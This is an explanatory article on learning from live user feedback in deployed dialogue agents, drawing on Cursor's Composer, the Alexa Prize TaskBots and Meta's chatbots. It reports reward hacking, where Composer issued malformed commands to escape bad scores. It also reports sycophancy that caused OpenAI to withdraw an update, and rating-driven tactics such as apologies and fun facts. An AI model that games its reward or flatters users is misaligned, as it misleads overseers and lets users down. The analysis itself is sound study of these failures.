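# Learning from live user feedback in deployed dialogue agents, and the risks of adapting them to individual users

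## How a deployed dialogue agent learns from its users

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people, in writing or by voice. A task agent is a dialogue agent that also helps its user do something, such as cook a recipe or book a flight. Developers have traditionally trained these programs on a fixed collection of example conversations, released them, and left them unchanged until the next version. But users react to an agent by leaving star ratings, pressing a thumbs-up button, correcting mistakes, rephrasing a failed request, or giving up. Developers can collect these reactions and use them to change the agent while it stays in service.

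A deployed dialogue agent learns from its users in a repeating loop. The agent talks with users, software logs each user's reaction beside the reply that prompted it, the developers or their automated systems change the agent, and the new version talks with users again. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, runs a fast version of this loop for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects text from users' sessions, converts the users' behaviour into scores, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output), tests the result for new faults, and releases it if the tests go well.

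Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a written comment. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers interpret as a judgement, such as leaving, or keeping the code an agent wrote. A single message can contain a lot of either kind. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) pairs each of the agent's replies with the user's next message and sorts the reactions into five types: a complaint that the agent ignored a stated requirement, a constraint the agent could have inferred, a bare rejection, a comparison between products, and a change of topic or abandonment. A bare rejection shows that something went wrong, while a comparison also shows what the shopper would have preferred.

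### The cooking assistant

In an invented example, a cooking assistant talks people through recipes and then asks for a rating of one to five stars, much like the bots that university teams built for Amazon's Alexa Prize TaskBot competitions. Whenever a recipe contains chicken, the assistant insists that the cook heat the meat to 165°F (74°C) and check the temperature with a thermometer. The US government's chart, *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature*, gives the same figure for all poultry. One regular user gives one star whenever the assistant insists on this, and four or five stars otherwise.

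The assistant can't tell from a one-star rating what he objects to. If the reminder bores him, the assistant could shorten it. If the meat comes out dry, it could suggest a cut that stays moist at 165°F. If he wants approval for a lower temperature, it should decline.

Users can't always tell whether an answer was good. Undercooked chicken often does no harm on a given evening, so a cook who judges it by taste may give risky advice five stars. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) measured how far user approval can differ from actual success. He retrained small language models every night on attempts that a separate program had classed as successes, based only on the user's request and reaction. In one experiment the simulated customer, much like the cook, could not check the result, because he saw the conversation but not the company database the agent was supposed to change.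 The program read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a simulated shop where the shopper did know the outcome, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, then declined. The models were very small and the users were simulated, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for commercial services.

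### Users and paid annotators

Most training on human judgement has relied on people other than users. Companies pay annotators to compare or grade replies according to written guidelines, and training on their verdicts is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator whose guidelines include a chart of safe cooking temperatures for poultry will mark down a chicken recipe that omits the temperature, regardless of how he cooks at home. Users follow no guidelines, but they have a stake in the result and know things annotators do not, such as whether the recipe was easy to follow while cooking.

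In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue from their work on Meta's chatbot that annotators' priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. They trained on users' "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to replies. Their argument supports listening to users, but it is a weak reason to dismiss annotators, and they still used annotators' judgements to score helpfulness and safety separately. They had good reason to keep these scores, because their predictor of Love reactions sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, which users seldom like. Filtering the training data for this bias barely helped. The cooking assistant's advice about using a thermometer would probably score poorly too.

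User feedback is also sparse. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a Love reaction. These reactions clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including companionship and personal writing, and often came at a warm goodbye. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes good feedback as sparse and hard to elicit, and lists verifiability as one of four barriers to giving it. A developer who trains on ratings therefore learns from a small and probably unrepresentative part of the public.

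### How a reaction changes behaviour

The policy is the part of an agent that decides what to say or do next. It can be a set of hand-written rules or, in an agent that runs on a large language model, the model itself.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning is used to train ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

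Users cannot rate every reply that training generates, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the rating. Han and colleagues built theirs to estimate

P(Love reaction | conversation so far, reply),

the probability that a user would attach a heart to this reply in this conversation. They trained it on a million examples, having raised the share of loved replies in the data to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. A reward model for the cooking assistant would predict stars in the same way. If enough cooks resemble the man with the dry chicken, it will predict fewer stars for any reply that mentions a thermometer, and training will make such replies rarer.

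Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving at what the designers wanted to measure. Cursor encountered it with Composer, an agent that works by issuing commands to other software. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which a command was malformed. Training then favoured deliberately issuing malformed commands on tasks Composer was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a bad score. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures.

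Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic cooking assistant, for example, would praise a cook's instinct for when chicken is done even if that instinct was wrong. Sycophancy is an obvious way to hack a reward based on approval, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because of it.

Data are on-policy when they come from conversations with the version of the agent now in training. Older conversations record how people reacted to replies that the current version may no longer give. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for their short cycle, because training on stale data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. An A/B test assigns users at random to different versions of the agent and compares the results. If half of the cooks get a long reminder and half a short one,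 a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce comes from the reminder and not from the kind of cook who prefers it. The test covers only what the developers record, so it would include star ratings but miss a stomach upset two days later.

Researchers tried this loop on question-answering programs a decade ago. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) had a teacher ask questions and then reward or comment on the bot's answers, and they retrained the bot on the results. When the bot learned by predicting the teacher's comments, its accuracy in a simulator was 1.00, 0.30, 1.00 and 0.29 over four successive rounds. Once it was nearly always right, it received too few negative comments to learn from and began to give the same output to every question. Its new errors then drew negative comments again, and it recovered. Balancing positive and negative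 comments in training fixed this, as did making the bot answer at random half of the time. Li and colleagues also collected comments from people, but these people were paid crowd workers who had the correct answers in front of them, and the bot learned from one batch of 10,000 questions, so the experiment did not test live learning from the public.

### What "real time" can mean

Developers use the phrase "real time" for changes that differ greatly in how long they last and how many people they touch.

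An agent can adjust within a conversation without any change to its weights, because a language model reads the conversation so far before it writes each reply. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) calls this in-context learning and contrasts it with in-weight learning, which changes the model itself. When the cook complains about the thermometer, the assistant can shorten the reminder to "165°F in the thickest part" for the rest of the evening. It could also make the mistake of dropping the reminder entirely, but that mistake would end with the conversation.

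An agent can also keep notes between conversations and look them up later. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that agents in continuous service adapt mostly in this way. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and let it write a short rule after each simulated banking conversation. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without such notes when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it was also given the correct solution after each failure. The study comes from a company that sells the memory system, and its verdicts were always right because the benchmark computed them from the database, which makes them much more reliable than star ratings.

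In the cook's case the note might read "prefers brief safety reminders", which is harmless, or "dislikes temperature warnings", which could stop the assistant from warning him months later when he roasts a turkey for guests. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *MemEvoBench*, which includes food safety among its seven domains. They gave nine language models a memory that mixed sound and misleading entries and ran each through three rounds of related questions or tasks, adding each response to the memory. In one condition a simulated user also marked down safe but inconvenient responses and praised risky shortcuts. In the first round about 75% of responses were unsafe with or without this user, going by the results for each model (the paper's prose gives 71.6% for the biased condition, which its own table does not support). By the third round the share was about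 88% with the biased feedback and about 80% without it. The gap of about eight points, which opened after only two rounds of feedback, is more informative than the high starting point, which reflects a test designed to mislead the models.

The slowest kind of change alters the shared system for everyone. Cursor can do this several times a day. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in the year before May 2025. One man's star ratings have little effect on these updates. If most cooks welcome the reminder, he will keep hearing it even if he complains. If many share his irritation, the reminder may appear less often for everyone, including a beginner who has never cooked a chicken and would not know to ask.

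### Everyone, a group, or one person

How fast an agent changes is a separate choice from whom it changes for. The notes in the banking experiment could serve any customer, while Kongsilp's nightly retraining gave one simulated user his own model. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes preferences shared by all users, those shared by a type of user, and those of a single user.

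OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argues that no single default can suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. The natural response is personalisation, which means making the agent behave differently for one user because of what is known about that user. But one person rarely supplies enough feedback to learn from, so *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends pooling feedback from groups of people with similar tastes. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

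Grouping users can cause other errors. Suppose the developers put the man with the dry chicken among "experienced cooks", with everyone else who skips the basic instructions. Nearly all of them will like shorter explanations of how to chop an onion. But if the agent also stops giving the cooking temperature for poultry because of the group's low ratings, people who never complained about it will lose it too.

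### Where the aims part

Consistency means giving equivalent answers to equivalent requests, across users, sessions and versions. Reliability means completing the task correctly and safely every time, not just on average. An assistant that tells everyone to stop cooking at 140°F when the safe temperature is 165°F is consistent but unreliable. An assistant can personalise its style and remain both consistent and reliable, for example by giving a beginner a paragraph and an experienced cook five words, with 165°F in both. Problems arise when the temperature itself depends on who is asking or on last week's star ratings. A shared update can cause the same problem without any personalisation if it makes the assistant give different temperatures from one day to the next.

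Average ratings are a poor way to catch this, because a cooking assistant that gives the right temperature nine times in ten could still have excellent reviews. The benchmark behind the banking experiment has a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent completes it in all *k* attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it meets this standard with probability *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore complete a task four times in a row only about 66% of the time.

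## How Alexa Prize teams used live ratings to change their bots

Amazon's TaskBot competitions released ten assistants for cooking and home repair to the public at the same time and ranked them mainly by average star rating. The competitions were part of the Alexa Prize, a programme that began in 2016 and let university teams test conversational software on owners of Amazon's Alexa voice devices. According to Agichtein, Maarek and Rokhlenko's *Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge*, Amazon launched the contest in March 2021, planned to run it for three years, and gave each team a $250,000 research grant. The organisers' papers cover the 2021–22 and 2022–23 rounds but do not establish whether the programme still runs.

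In the 2017 SocialBot competition, the first Alexa Prize contest, fifteen bots tried to hold conversations about subjects such as sport, films and politics. A user who said "Alexa, let's chat" got one of them at random and rated it afterwards from one to five stars. According to Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) in *Conversational AI*, Amazon hid each bot's identity to keep the ratings unbiased. Two bots, Alana and MILABot, generated several candidate replies to each remark and chose among them with a ranker trained directly on users' ratings. MILABot's ranker used reinforcement learning. The average rating of the three finalists rose from 2.77 stars to 3.45. Ram and colleagues concluded that work on the conversational experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains, and that teams which neglected it to focus on the science did not become users' favourites.

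### The rules of the TaskBot contest

When a user said "Alexa, let's work together", Amazon connected them to one of the ten TaskBots. The bot searched recipes from Whole Foods Market and how-to articles from wikiHow, offered a few choices, and then took the user through the steps by voice and, if the device had one, on a screen. *Alexa, Let's Work Together* (Gottardi, Ipek and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the user left, Alexa asked "How helpful was this TaskBot in assisting you?" and took a rating from one to five. Alexa then asked whether the user had completed the task and invited a spoken comment.

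Each team received its own ratings, transcripts of the comments, and an anonymous leaderboard showing every bot's average. *Advancing conversational task assistance* (Agichtein, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) reports that the leaderboard arrived daily in the second round. The students had good reason to care about their ratings, which affected which teams advanced. A panel of judges then tested the five finalists in private. The second round's first prize was $500,000 and its second prize was $100,000, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt team creates ‘inclusive,’ ‘collaborative’ AI for Amazon competition*.

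### From a rating to a new release

Students read the logs, worked out what had gone wrong, changed the code or trained a new component, and released the result. The bots did not retrain themselves on their ratings. *Howdy Y'all*, by Alfifi, Dong and colleagues, describes this routine for Texas A&M University's bot of the same name. A dashboard stored every conversation along with the bot's interpretation of each request. Six team members read 4,819 turns and labelled what the user wanted, choosing from 27 possibilities such as the next step, a substitute ingredient, or help. The team trained a model on 3,169 of these labels. It interpreted 89% of test requests correctly when given the preceding conversation and 82% without it, but it did much worse on rare requests, for which the logs held few examples.

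The students also found problems in the logs that they had not planned for. Alexa's speech recogniser turned "start task" into "start cast" and "fart task", so they added a rule that matches words by sound. The search also returned unsuitable articles, such as one about overcoming embarrassment in public restrooms for the request "how to clean my restroom". The students built a new search, which put a suitable article in its first ten results 82% of the time on a small set of requests from logged conversations, compared with 44% for the old one. Finding the right article helps users with their task, whether or not it raised the bot's ratings.

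Amazon gave the teams a toolkit, CoBot, for building and releasing their bots. For the second round, CoBot let teams update one component without redeploying the others, which cut release time from 20 minutes to under five. Agichtein and colleagues estimate that this saved 200 days of development time over the competition. The five minutes cover only installing a change that students have already thought of and written, so they are not comparable to Cursor's five-hour cycle.

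When people read and labeled real traffic, they also found a weakness that star ratings would almost certainly have missed, because the requests involved were too rare to have much effect on an average rating. Amazon gave the teams a program to catch requests that a TaskBot must not answer, such as how to make a gun or whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy. Agichtein and colleagues report that the program scored about 93 out of 100 on prepared examples but 57 on real requests from November 2022. The measure counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives every category equal weight. The score of 57 is imprecise because the sample held only seven harmful requests and one about suicide.

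### The touch-screen form

People can easily walk away from a spoken survey. During the 2023 semifinals, Amazon added a form on devices with screens where users could tap a star rating and then the reasons for it. Those who gave four or five stars could choose from "Informative", "Understood me", "Relevant visuals", "Interesting topics" and "Clear explanations". Those who gave fewer could ask for better tasks, more details, clearer instructions, alternatives or faster responses. The share of conversations over 30 seconds that ended with a rating rose from 30% to 40%, and the share of responses with feedback beyond the rating rose from 33% to 60%.

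The form gave teams more information, but only about matters Amazon had listed. The man with the dry chicken could give one star and tap "Offer alternatives", which might prompt a student to try recommending a different cut. The form had no button for "stop reminding me about the thermometer". It also gave unhappy users no option to report wrong or unsafe instructions, though that would be the most valuable thing a cook could tell the developers. Six in ten of the longer conversations still ended without a rating.

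### Apologies, actions and misheard words

Howdy Y'all also used past ratings to steer ongoing conversations. The bot tracked features such as the length of the conversation and how often it had given a generic reply because it had nothing suitable to say. It then predicted the user's rating from the ratings of earlier conversations with similar features. If the prediction fell below a threshold, the bot apologised in a sympathetic tone.

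The apology could easily raise the rating without helping with the task. A cook who has asked three times for chicken thighs and been offered something else each time still has no recipe after the apology, though he may give two stars instead of one. If that happens often, the ratings also become less useful as evidence, since failed conversations no longer stand out. Alfifi and colleagues report neither the accuracy of the predictions nor the apology's effect on ratings or completed tasks. Amazon had trained its own rating predictor on 60,000 conversations in 2017, and Ram and colleagues put its typical error at 1.3 stars on the five-star scale and its correlation with the real ratings at 0.35. A bot that relied on predictions this rough would apologise to many satisfied users. The prediction might have been more useful for triggering practical help, such as the message Howdy Y'all already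 had for users who got stuck between steps, which listed the commands for moving around a recipe.

The University of Glasgow team used live conversations to improve how its bot, GRILL, decided what to do next. A model chose each action based on the user's words and the conversation so far. In the first round, the team started with only 50 examples and built up to more than 600, with people helping to produce them. By the second round, it could train a language model on annotated logs of real users. It added artificial conversations because a model trained on the logs alone could have become biased towards particular kinds of request.

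The organisers don't mention ratings when they describe GRILL's training. The model apparently learned which action suited a request and wasn't rewarded for charming the user, so it was more likely than Howdy Y'all's apology to improve the bot's help with the task. This is only a reasonable guess, because neither overview of the competition compares GRILL's errors or completed tasks before and after the change.

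The evidence is much better for ISABEL, from the University of Pittsburgh, because its team counted errors separately from ratings. Speech recognition failed at least once in 13% of the dialogues in one hand-annotated sample and in 18% in a later one. Alexa's recogniser supplies up to five guesses at what a user said, and ISABEL compared their wording and sound with what the user was likely to say at that point, such as the name of a recipe it had just offered. When the recogniser produced "chicken burglar", ISABEL could ask whether the user meant "chicken burger".

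Sicilia, Asano and colleagues (2023) report in *ISABEL* that the live version corrected 32% of the errors it targeted. It targeted 34% of all speech errors, so it corrected about one in nine overall. Agichtein and colleagues' summary says the method overcame 30% of errors, without mentioning that it targeted only some of them. Dialogues with a corrected error were rated 1.3 stars higher, a statistically significant difference.

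A gain of 1.3 stars seems too large to come from one good question alone. Errors are easier to correct when the recogniser gets the rest of the sentence right, and those conversations may have been going well anyway. The team was also releasing other improvements at the time. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (Asano, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the ratings, adjusting for the date and the number of turns. Conversations in which a correction worked still scored 0.8 to 1 point higher than those in which ISABEL missed an error. Ratings did not differ significantly between conversations in which ISABEL proposed a correction, rightly or wrongly, and all the others. This is a demanding comparison because the second group includes the many conversations in which the recogniser made no mistake.

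ISABEL helped some users get the recipe they had asked for, but it is still uncertain how much this raised their ratings. The team could have found out by switching the correction off for a random half of users.

### Higher ratings, few finished tasks

In the first round, the finalists' average rating rose 19.6% over 24 weeks, from 2.7 to 3.23. Over the whole competition, only 16% of users said they had completed their task, but this share rose over time, steadily after week 12.

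Gottardi and colleagues calculated the 16% by dividing the number of users who answered "yes" by the number of all interactions, excluding those that resumed an earlier task. Anyone who left without answering therefore counts as not having finished. So do the many users who never intended to cook and only wanted to see what a TaskBot could do. In the cooking domain, the average user spent about five turns looking for a recipe and one and a half following it. Some users who answered "yes" may not have cooked anything either. They spent an average of 4.7 turns on the steps of a recipe, fewer than a typical recipe has, and Gottardi and colleagues suspect that some were only reading through it.

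Users who are browsing can sincerely give a bot four stars for entertaining them. Amazon saw this with a TaskBot it built to test features. From 24 December 2022 to 17 January 2023, the bot offered users fun facts while they cooked, for example that the US president traditionally pardons a turkey at Thanksgiving. Its average rating rose by about 40% and its conversations grew about 37% longer. Knowing about the pardon doesn't help anyone cook a turkey. The facts may have kept some users going to the end of a recipe, but Agichtein and colleagues give no completion figures for the experiment.

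In the second round, the finalists' average rating rose from below 3.0 to above 3.3. Each week's best daily score by any finalist settled at around 4.0. Average task completion dipped during the semifinals but recovered by the finals, while the best completion rate rose. Conversations still averaged just under five minutes, too short to cook most meals. Agichtein and colleagues advise against comparing the two years' ratings because the second year had more users with screens and more who were only exploring.

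The 2023 finals better tested whether the bots could help, because judges and testers tried to make guacamole and fold origami with each finalist, pausing and making mistakes as people do. Agichtein and colleagues found these conversations far more substantive, and much harder for the bots to handle, than conversations in which someone only talked about a task. They also came to see relying on satisfaction ratings as a problem and suggested that future contests explore other measures.

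### What else could have raised the ratings

The finalists improved their bots and their ratings went up, but the improvements may not have caused the whole rise. Several other things changed in the same months or between the phases of a contest.

- Amazon advertised the second-round bots on the home screens of Alexa devices, and daily traffic grew to about a thousand times that of the same period a year before. People who respond to an advertisement may want something different from people who need a recipe.
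- The advertisements appeared on devices with screens, so more users saw pictures and videos along with the spoken instructions.
- The public phase of the first round began in November and ran into May. Holiday cooks and spring cooks may ask for different dishes and be in different moods when they rate them.
- The touch-screen form arrived partway through the second round and brought in ratings from people who would not have answered aloud.
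- All the bots depended on components that Amazon was improving. During the 2017 contest the error rate of its speech recogniser fell by nearly a third on test conversations.
- "Finalists" are by definition the teams that had done well by the end. Tracing only their scores back to the start probably shows a steeper climb than the typical team managed.

A change in the audience alone could account for a rise of this size. Suppose people who come to cook give a bot 4 stars on average and people who are browsing give it 2.5. The bot then averages 2.8 if one user in five has come to cook and 3.25 if half have, with no change to its code. In the 2017 contest, over a thousand Amazon employees judged the same bots as the public and ranked them in almost the same order, but their average rating was 20% lower. The employees were also asked a different question, about coherence and engagement, but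 the gap is as large as the finalists' entire gain in the first TaskBot round.

Keeping one bot unchanged and sending it a random share of users throughout would help separate the effect of a team's work from other causes of rising ratings. If the unchanged bot rises by 0.3 stars while a finalist rises by 0.5, about 0.2 stars of the finalist's rise came from its team's work. Amazon meant its in-house TaskBot to provide a stable baseline, but it also used that bot to try out new features, and its published results do not compare the finalists' ratings with the baseline's.

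Even a good baseline shows only the combined effect of a team's changes. To learn which change worked, a team has to test them one at a time. Amazon came close to this with a feature that asked users about their preferences when a search was too vague. Its bot averaged 3.16 stars in the week before the feature's release and 3.78 in the week after. Amazon released nothing else during that time, so other changes to the bot can't explain the rise, but different people may have used it in the second week. An A/B test would have addressed this by running both versions at the same time.

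The extra traffic in the second round made such tests practical. Amazon let teams use part of it for experiments whose ratings did not count towards the leaderboard. This was sensible, because teams would have little reason to try risky changes if a week of low ratings could lose them their place. Agichtein and colleagues describe this rule but don't report the results of the teams' tests.

To allow for strict and generous raters, they also took the users who had rated both of two bots and counted how many preferred the first. If the bots were equally good, each user would be equally likely to prefer either one, and 60 or more out of 100 would prefer the first only about 3% of the time. A result like that would be decent evidence that the first bot was better. However, the method only compares bots with each other, so it can't show whether either had improved since the month before. It also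 relies on users who came back, who may well be keener than the rest.

### Random bots and returning users

Assigning users to bots at random makes the contest fair, because every bot gets a similar mix of people, but it serves the users less well. Someone who asked for roast chicken on two evenings could get two different bots, each with its own search and its own way of explaining a recipe. They had no easy way to tell why the assistant had changed, because every team had to use the standard Alexa voice and the bots did not reveal which university had built them.

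Amazon made an exception to random assignment for unfinished tasks. In the first round, it asked returning users who had one whether they wanted to continue. If they declined, they got a new bot at random; otherwise they resumed where they had left off. Unfinished tasks expired after seven inactive days, and just over 10% of users resumed one. In the second round, Amazon also asked returning users whether they wanted to stay with the same bot, and used their answers as a second measure of quality. This gave users more continuity but made the ratings harder to interpret, because users who choose to stay with a bot presumably like it, so their later ratings will be higher than those of first-time users.

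The design also made it hard to learn about one person. If the man with the dry chicken declines to resume his old recipe each week, several bots will each receive one star from an apparent stranger, and their teams can't see what his low ratings have in common. The 2017 bots had slightly more information because Amazon gave them a scrambled code for each user, which a bot called Edina used to track which topics a returning user liked. But with fifteen bots and equal odds, a user would meet the same bot again on only about one in fifteen visits.

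Average ratings can also hide the fact that a bot works well for some groups and badly for others. Sicilia and colleagues compared how ISABEL handled requests containing "want to" and requests containing "wanna", which they took as a marker of African American Vernacular English. A version that ignored the context of the conversation understood every "want to" request but only 7% of the "wanna" requests. The version that used context understood 43% of the "wanna" requests. Sicilia and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and "wanna" is a weak marker, since Americans of every background say it. But a gap this wide is a serious failure of consistency. The team found it by labelling transcripts. A user whom ISABEL kept misunderstanding would have appeared in the ratings only as a low score, or not at all if they left without rating.

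## Choosing feedback signals and turning them into training data

Developers training an agent on its users' reactions have to decide which reactions to count and how to interpret them. The main candidates compare roughly as follows.

| Signal | What it measures | How often it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | The user's impression of a whole conversation | When the agent asks and the user bothers to answer | Entertaining but useless conversations can score well |
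| Thumbs up or down | Approval of one reply | For a few replies in every hundred | Users approve of wrong answers that they cannot check |
| Correction | A particular fault, and often its remedy | In many follow-up messages | The remedy may suit only the user who asked for it |
| Rephrased request | A reply that missed the point | In many follow-up messages | The user may have worded the first request badly or changed their mind |
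| Click | Interest in a link or suggestion | Constantly in a busy service, seldom in a new one | False but tempting suggestions attract clicks |
| Abandonment | The moment the user stopped | In every conversation | Satisfied and exasperated users leave in the same way |
| Task success | Whether the user got the job done | When developers can check the outcome | It ignores how long the job took and how annoying it was |

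Abandonment is the only one of these signals that every user supplies, and it is probably the hardest to interpret. A cook who closes the app at step three of a recipe may have given up, or may already know the remaining steps. An agent trained to prevent departures could learn to keep people talking. Abandonment is more useful in combination with other behaviour. For example, a cook who rephrases his request twice and then leaves has probably not found a recipe.

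Meta collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public through BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave at least one rating. About 2% of the bot's messages received a thumbs-up and about 2% a thumbs-down. A thumbs-up was therefore roughly twenty times as common as a Love reaction on Meta's later chatbot.

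Groups of three crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages, and the majority decided whether each was good. They approved of 90% of the messages that users had liked and 83% of those without any reaction, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down added much more. Users who gave one could choose a reason, and the crowdworkers approved of only 38% of the messages marked "off topic", though they approved of 53% of those marked "nonsensical". It is unclear from these figures whether the users who chose "nonsensical" were careless or knew something about their own questions that the crowdworkers did not.

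Feedback helps a model more when it explains how to fix an answer than when it only says the answer is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a language model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, mainly about programming and mathematics, and write feedback at three levels of detail. Other models then tried to repair the answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired 49% of them with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, went from 86% with no feedback to 96% with the full correction. The feedback in this test was always right, but real users are sometimes wrong, and a detailed but mistaken correction could do more damage than a mistaken thumbs-down.

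### When different people answer

Suppose that 30% of a cooking assistant's users rate it and that they give it 3.2 stars on average. The developers then introduce a simpler form, as Amazon did for the TaskBots. The same 30% still answer, and another 10% of users join them, giving 2.6 stars on average. These inputs are invented for illustration. The new score is

(0.30 × 3.2 + 0.10 × 2.6) / 0.40 = 3.05.

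The score has fallen by 0.15 stars although the assistant is unchanged. If the developers released an improvement that week, they might well withdraw it.

The new score covers more people than the old one but still leaves out 60% of users. The average for everyone would be 2.72 if the silent users would have given 2.5 stars on average, and 3.62 if they would have given 4. Collecting more ratings through the same form doesn't narrow this range, but paying annotators to judge a random sample of unrated conversations helps. Meta did this for BlenderBot 3 by having crowdworkers judge messages without reactions.

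An A/B test that uses the same rating form for both versions removes most of the bias from selective rating, because it affects both scores similarly. The test can still fail if one version changes which users leave ratings. For example, an assistant that apologises well might persuade annoyed users to stay long enough to give it two stars, which would lower its average.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

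Individual ratings vary so much that small differences between versions are hard to detect. A standard formula gives the number of ratings that each version needs:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread, and δ is the smallest difference the developers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With illustrative values of σ = 1.4 and δ = 0.1 stars, n is about 3,070 ratings per version. If 40% of users leave a rating, each version needs about 7,700 users. Detecting a difference of 0.05 stars takes four times as many ratings and users.

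A large service can collect this many ratings in a day, but a cook who rates the assistant once a week would take 59 years to supply 3,070 ratings for a single version. To detect even a one-star difference between two versions, he would have to rate each about 31 times, which would take more than a year in total. His ratings might vary less than the public's, so he might need fewer, but star ratings alone are still a slow way to fit an agent to one person.

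Rare failures are also hard to detect. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is its probability. Suppose an update doubles the rate of dangerous cooking advice from one conversation in 1,000 to two. To detect this reliably, the developers would need about 23,500 conversations with each version and would have to check all of them for dangerous advice. A test of 3,070 conversations per version would find dangerous advice in about three conversations with the old version and six with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

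### What follow-up messages are worth

Users write follow-up messages without being asked, so these could supply far more data than ratings. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. They labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations. Users' second messages contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, and praise was rare. Their broad definition of feedback includes requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although the user may only have thought of the labels after seeing the plot.

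Software has to find this feedback before anyone can train on it at scale. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Newer models probably do better, but even people disagree about whether a message contains feedback. Two annotators reached an agreement of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

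A more serious problem with praise is that rewarding every praised reply would also reward the model for answering some improper requests. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests when it could have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow well-written requests, so the value of praise depends on who is using the agent and why.

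Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. For conversations in which a user had complained, they had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write a better answer. They gave it the complaint in one condition and only the original request in the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind.

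The results for the WildChat data were mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 after training on the answers that used complaints and 6.38 after training on the others. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, training on the answers that used complaints led to much lower scores than training on the others. Vicuna scored 23.4 with them and 28.0 with the others, compared with 26.0 before any of this training. Mistral scored 31.8 with them and 51.7 with the others. A cruder method, which made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

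One likely reason is that many complaints add a requirement that was missing from the original request. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Training a model to answer the first message with a vegan recipe would teach it to assume a requirement that most people asking for pasta don't have. When the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. Keeping only these complaints seems essential when updating a model that everyone shares, but it discards about half of the feedback, including remarks that could help the agent serve the person who made them.

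Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that follow-up feedback is usable, and that it seems too noisy because of the automated judges researchers use to compare answers. In real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of users' complaints when it was shown them and 70% when it was not. But when the answer written with the complaint resolved it and the other answer didn't, a judge model picked the better answer just 34% of the time. Their analysis suggests that judges favour changes of style and miss errors they couldn't have corrected themselves.

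This argument is stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. An answer counted as resolved if it did what the user had asked, even if the user was mistaken, which gave an obvious advantage to models that were given the complaint. Human annotators' agreement with this check was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash could fix some planted errors only with feedback, and in 45% of these cases the judge still failed to pick the repaired answer, though some of these failures were ties.

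Automated judges therefore probably undervalue some feedback, and Liu and colleagues relied on one for their benchmarks. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only the revision of single answers and did not train a model on the feedback. A biased judge also seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 31.8 and 51.7.

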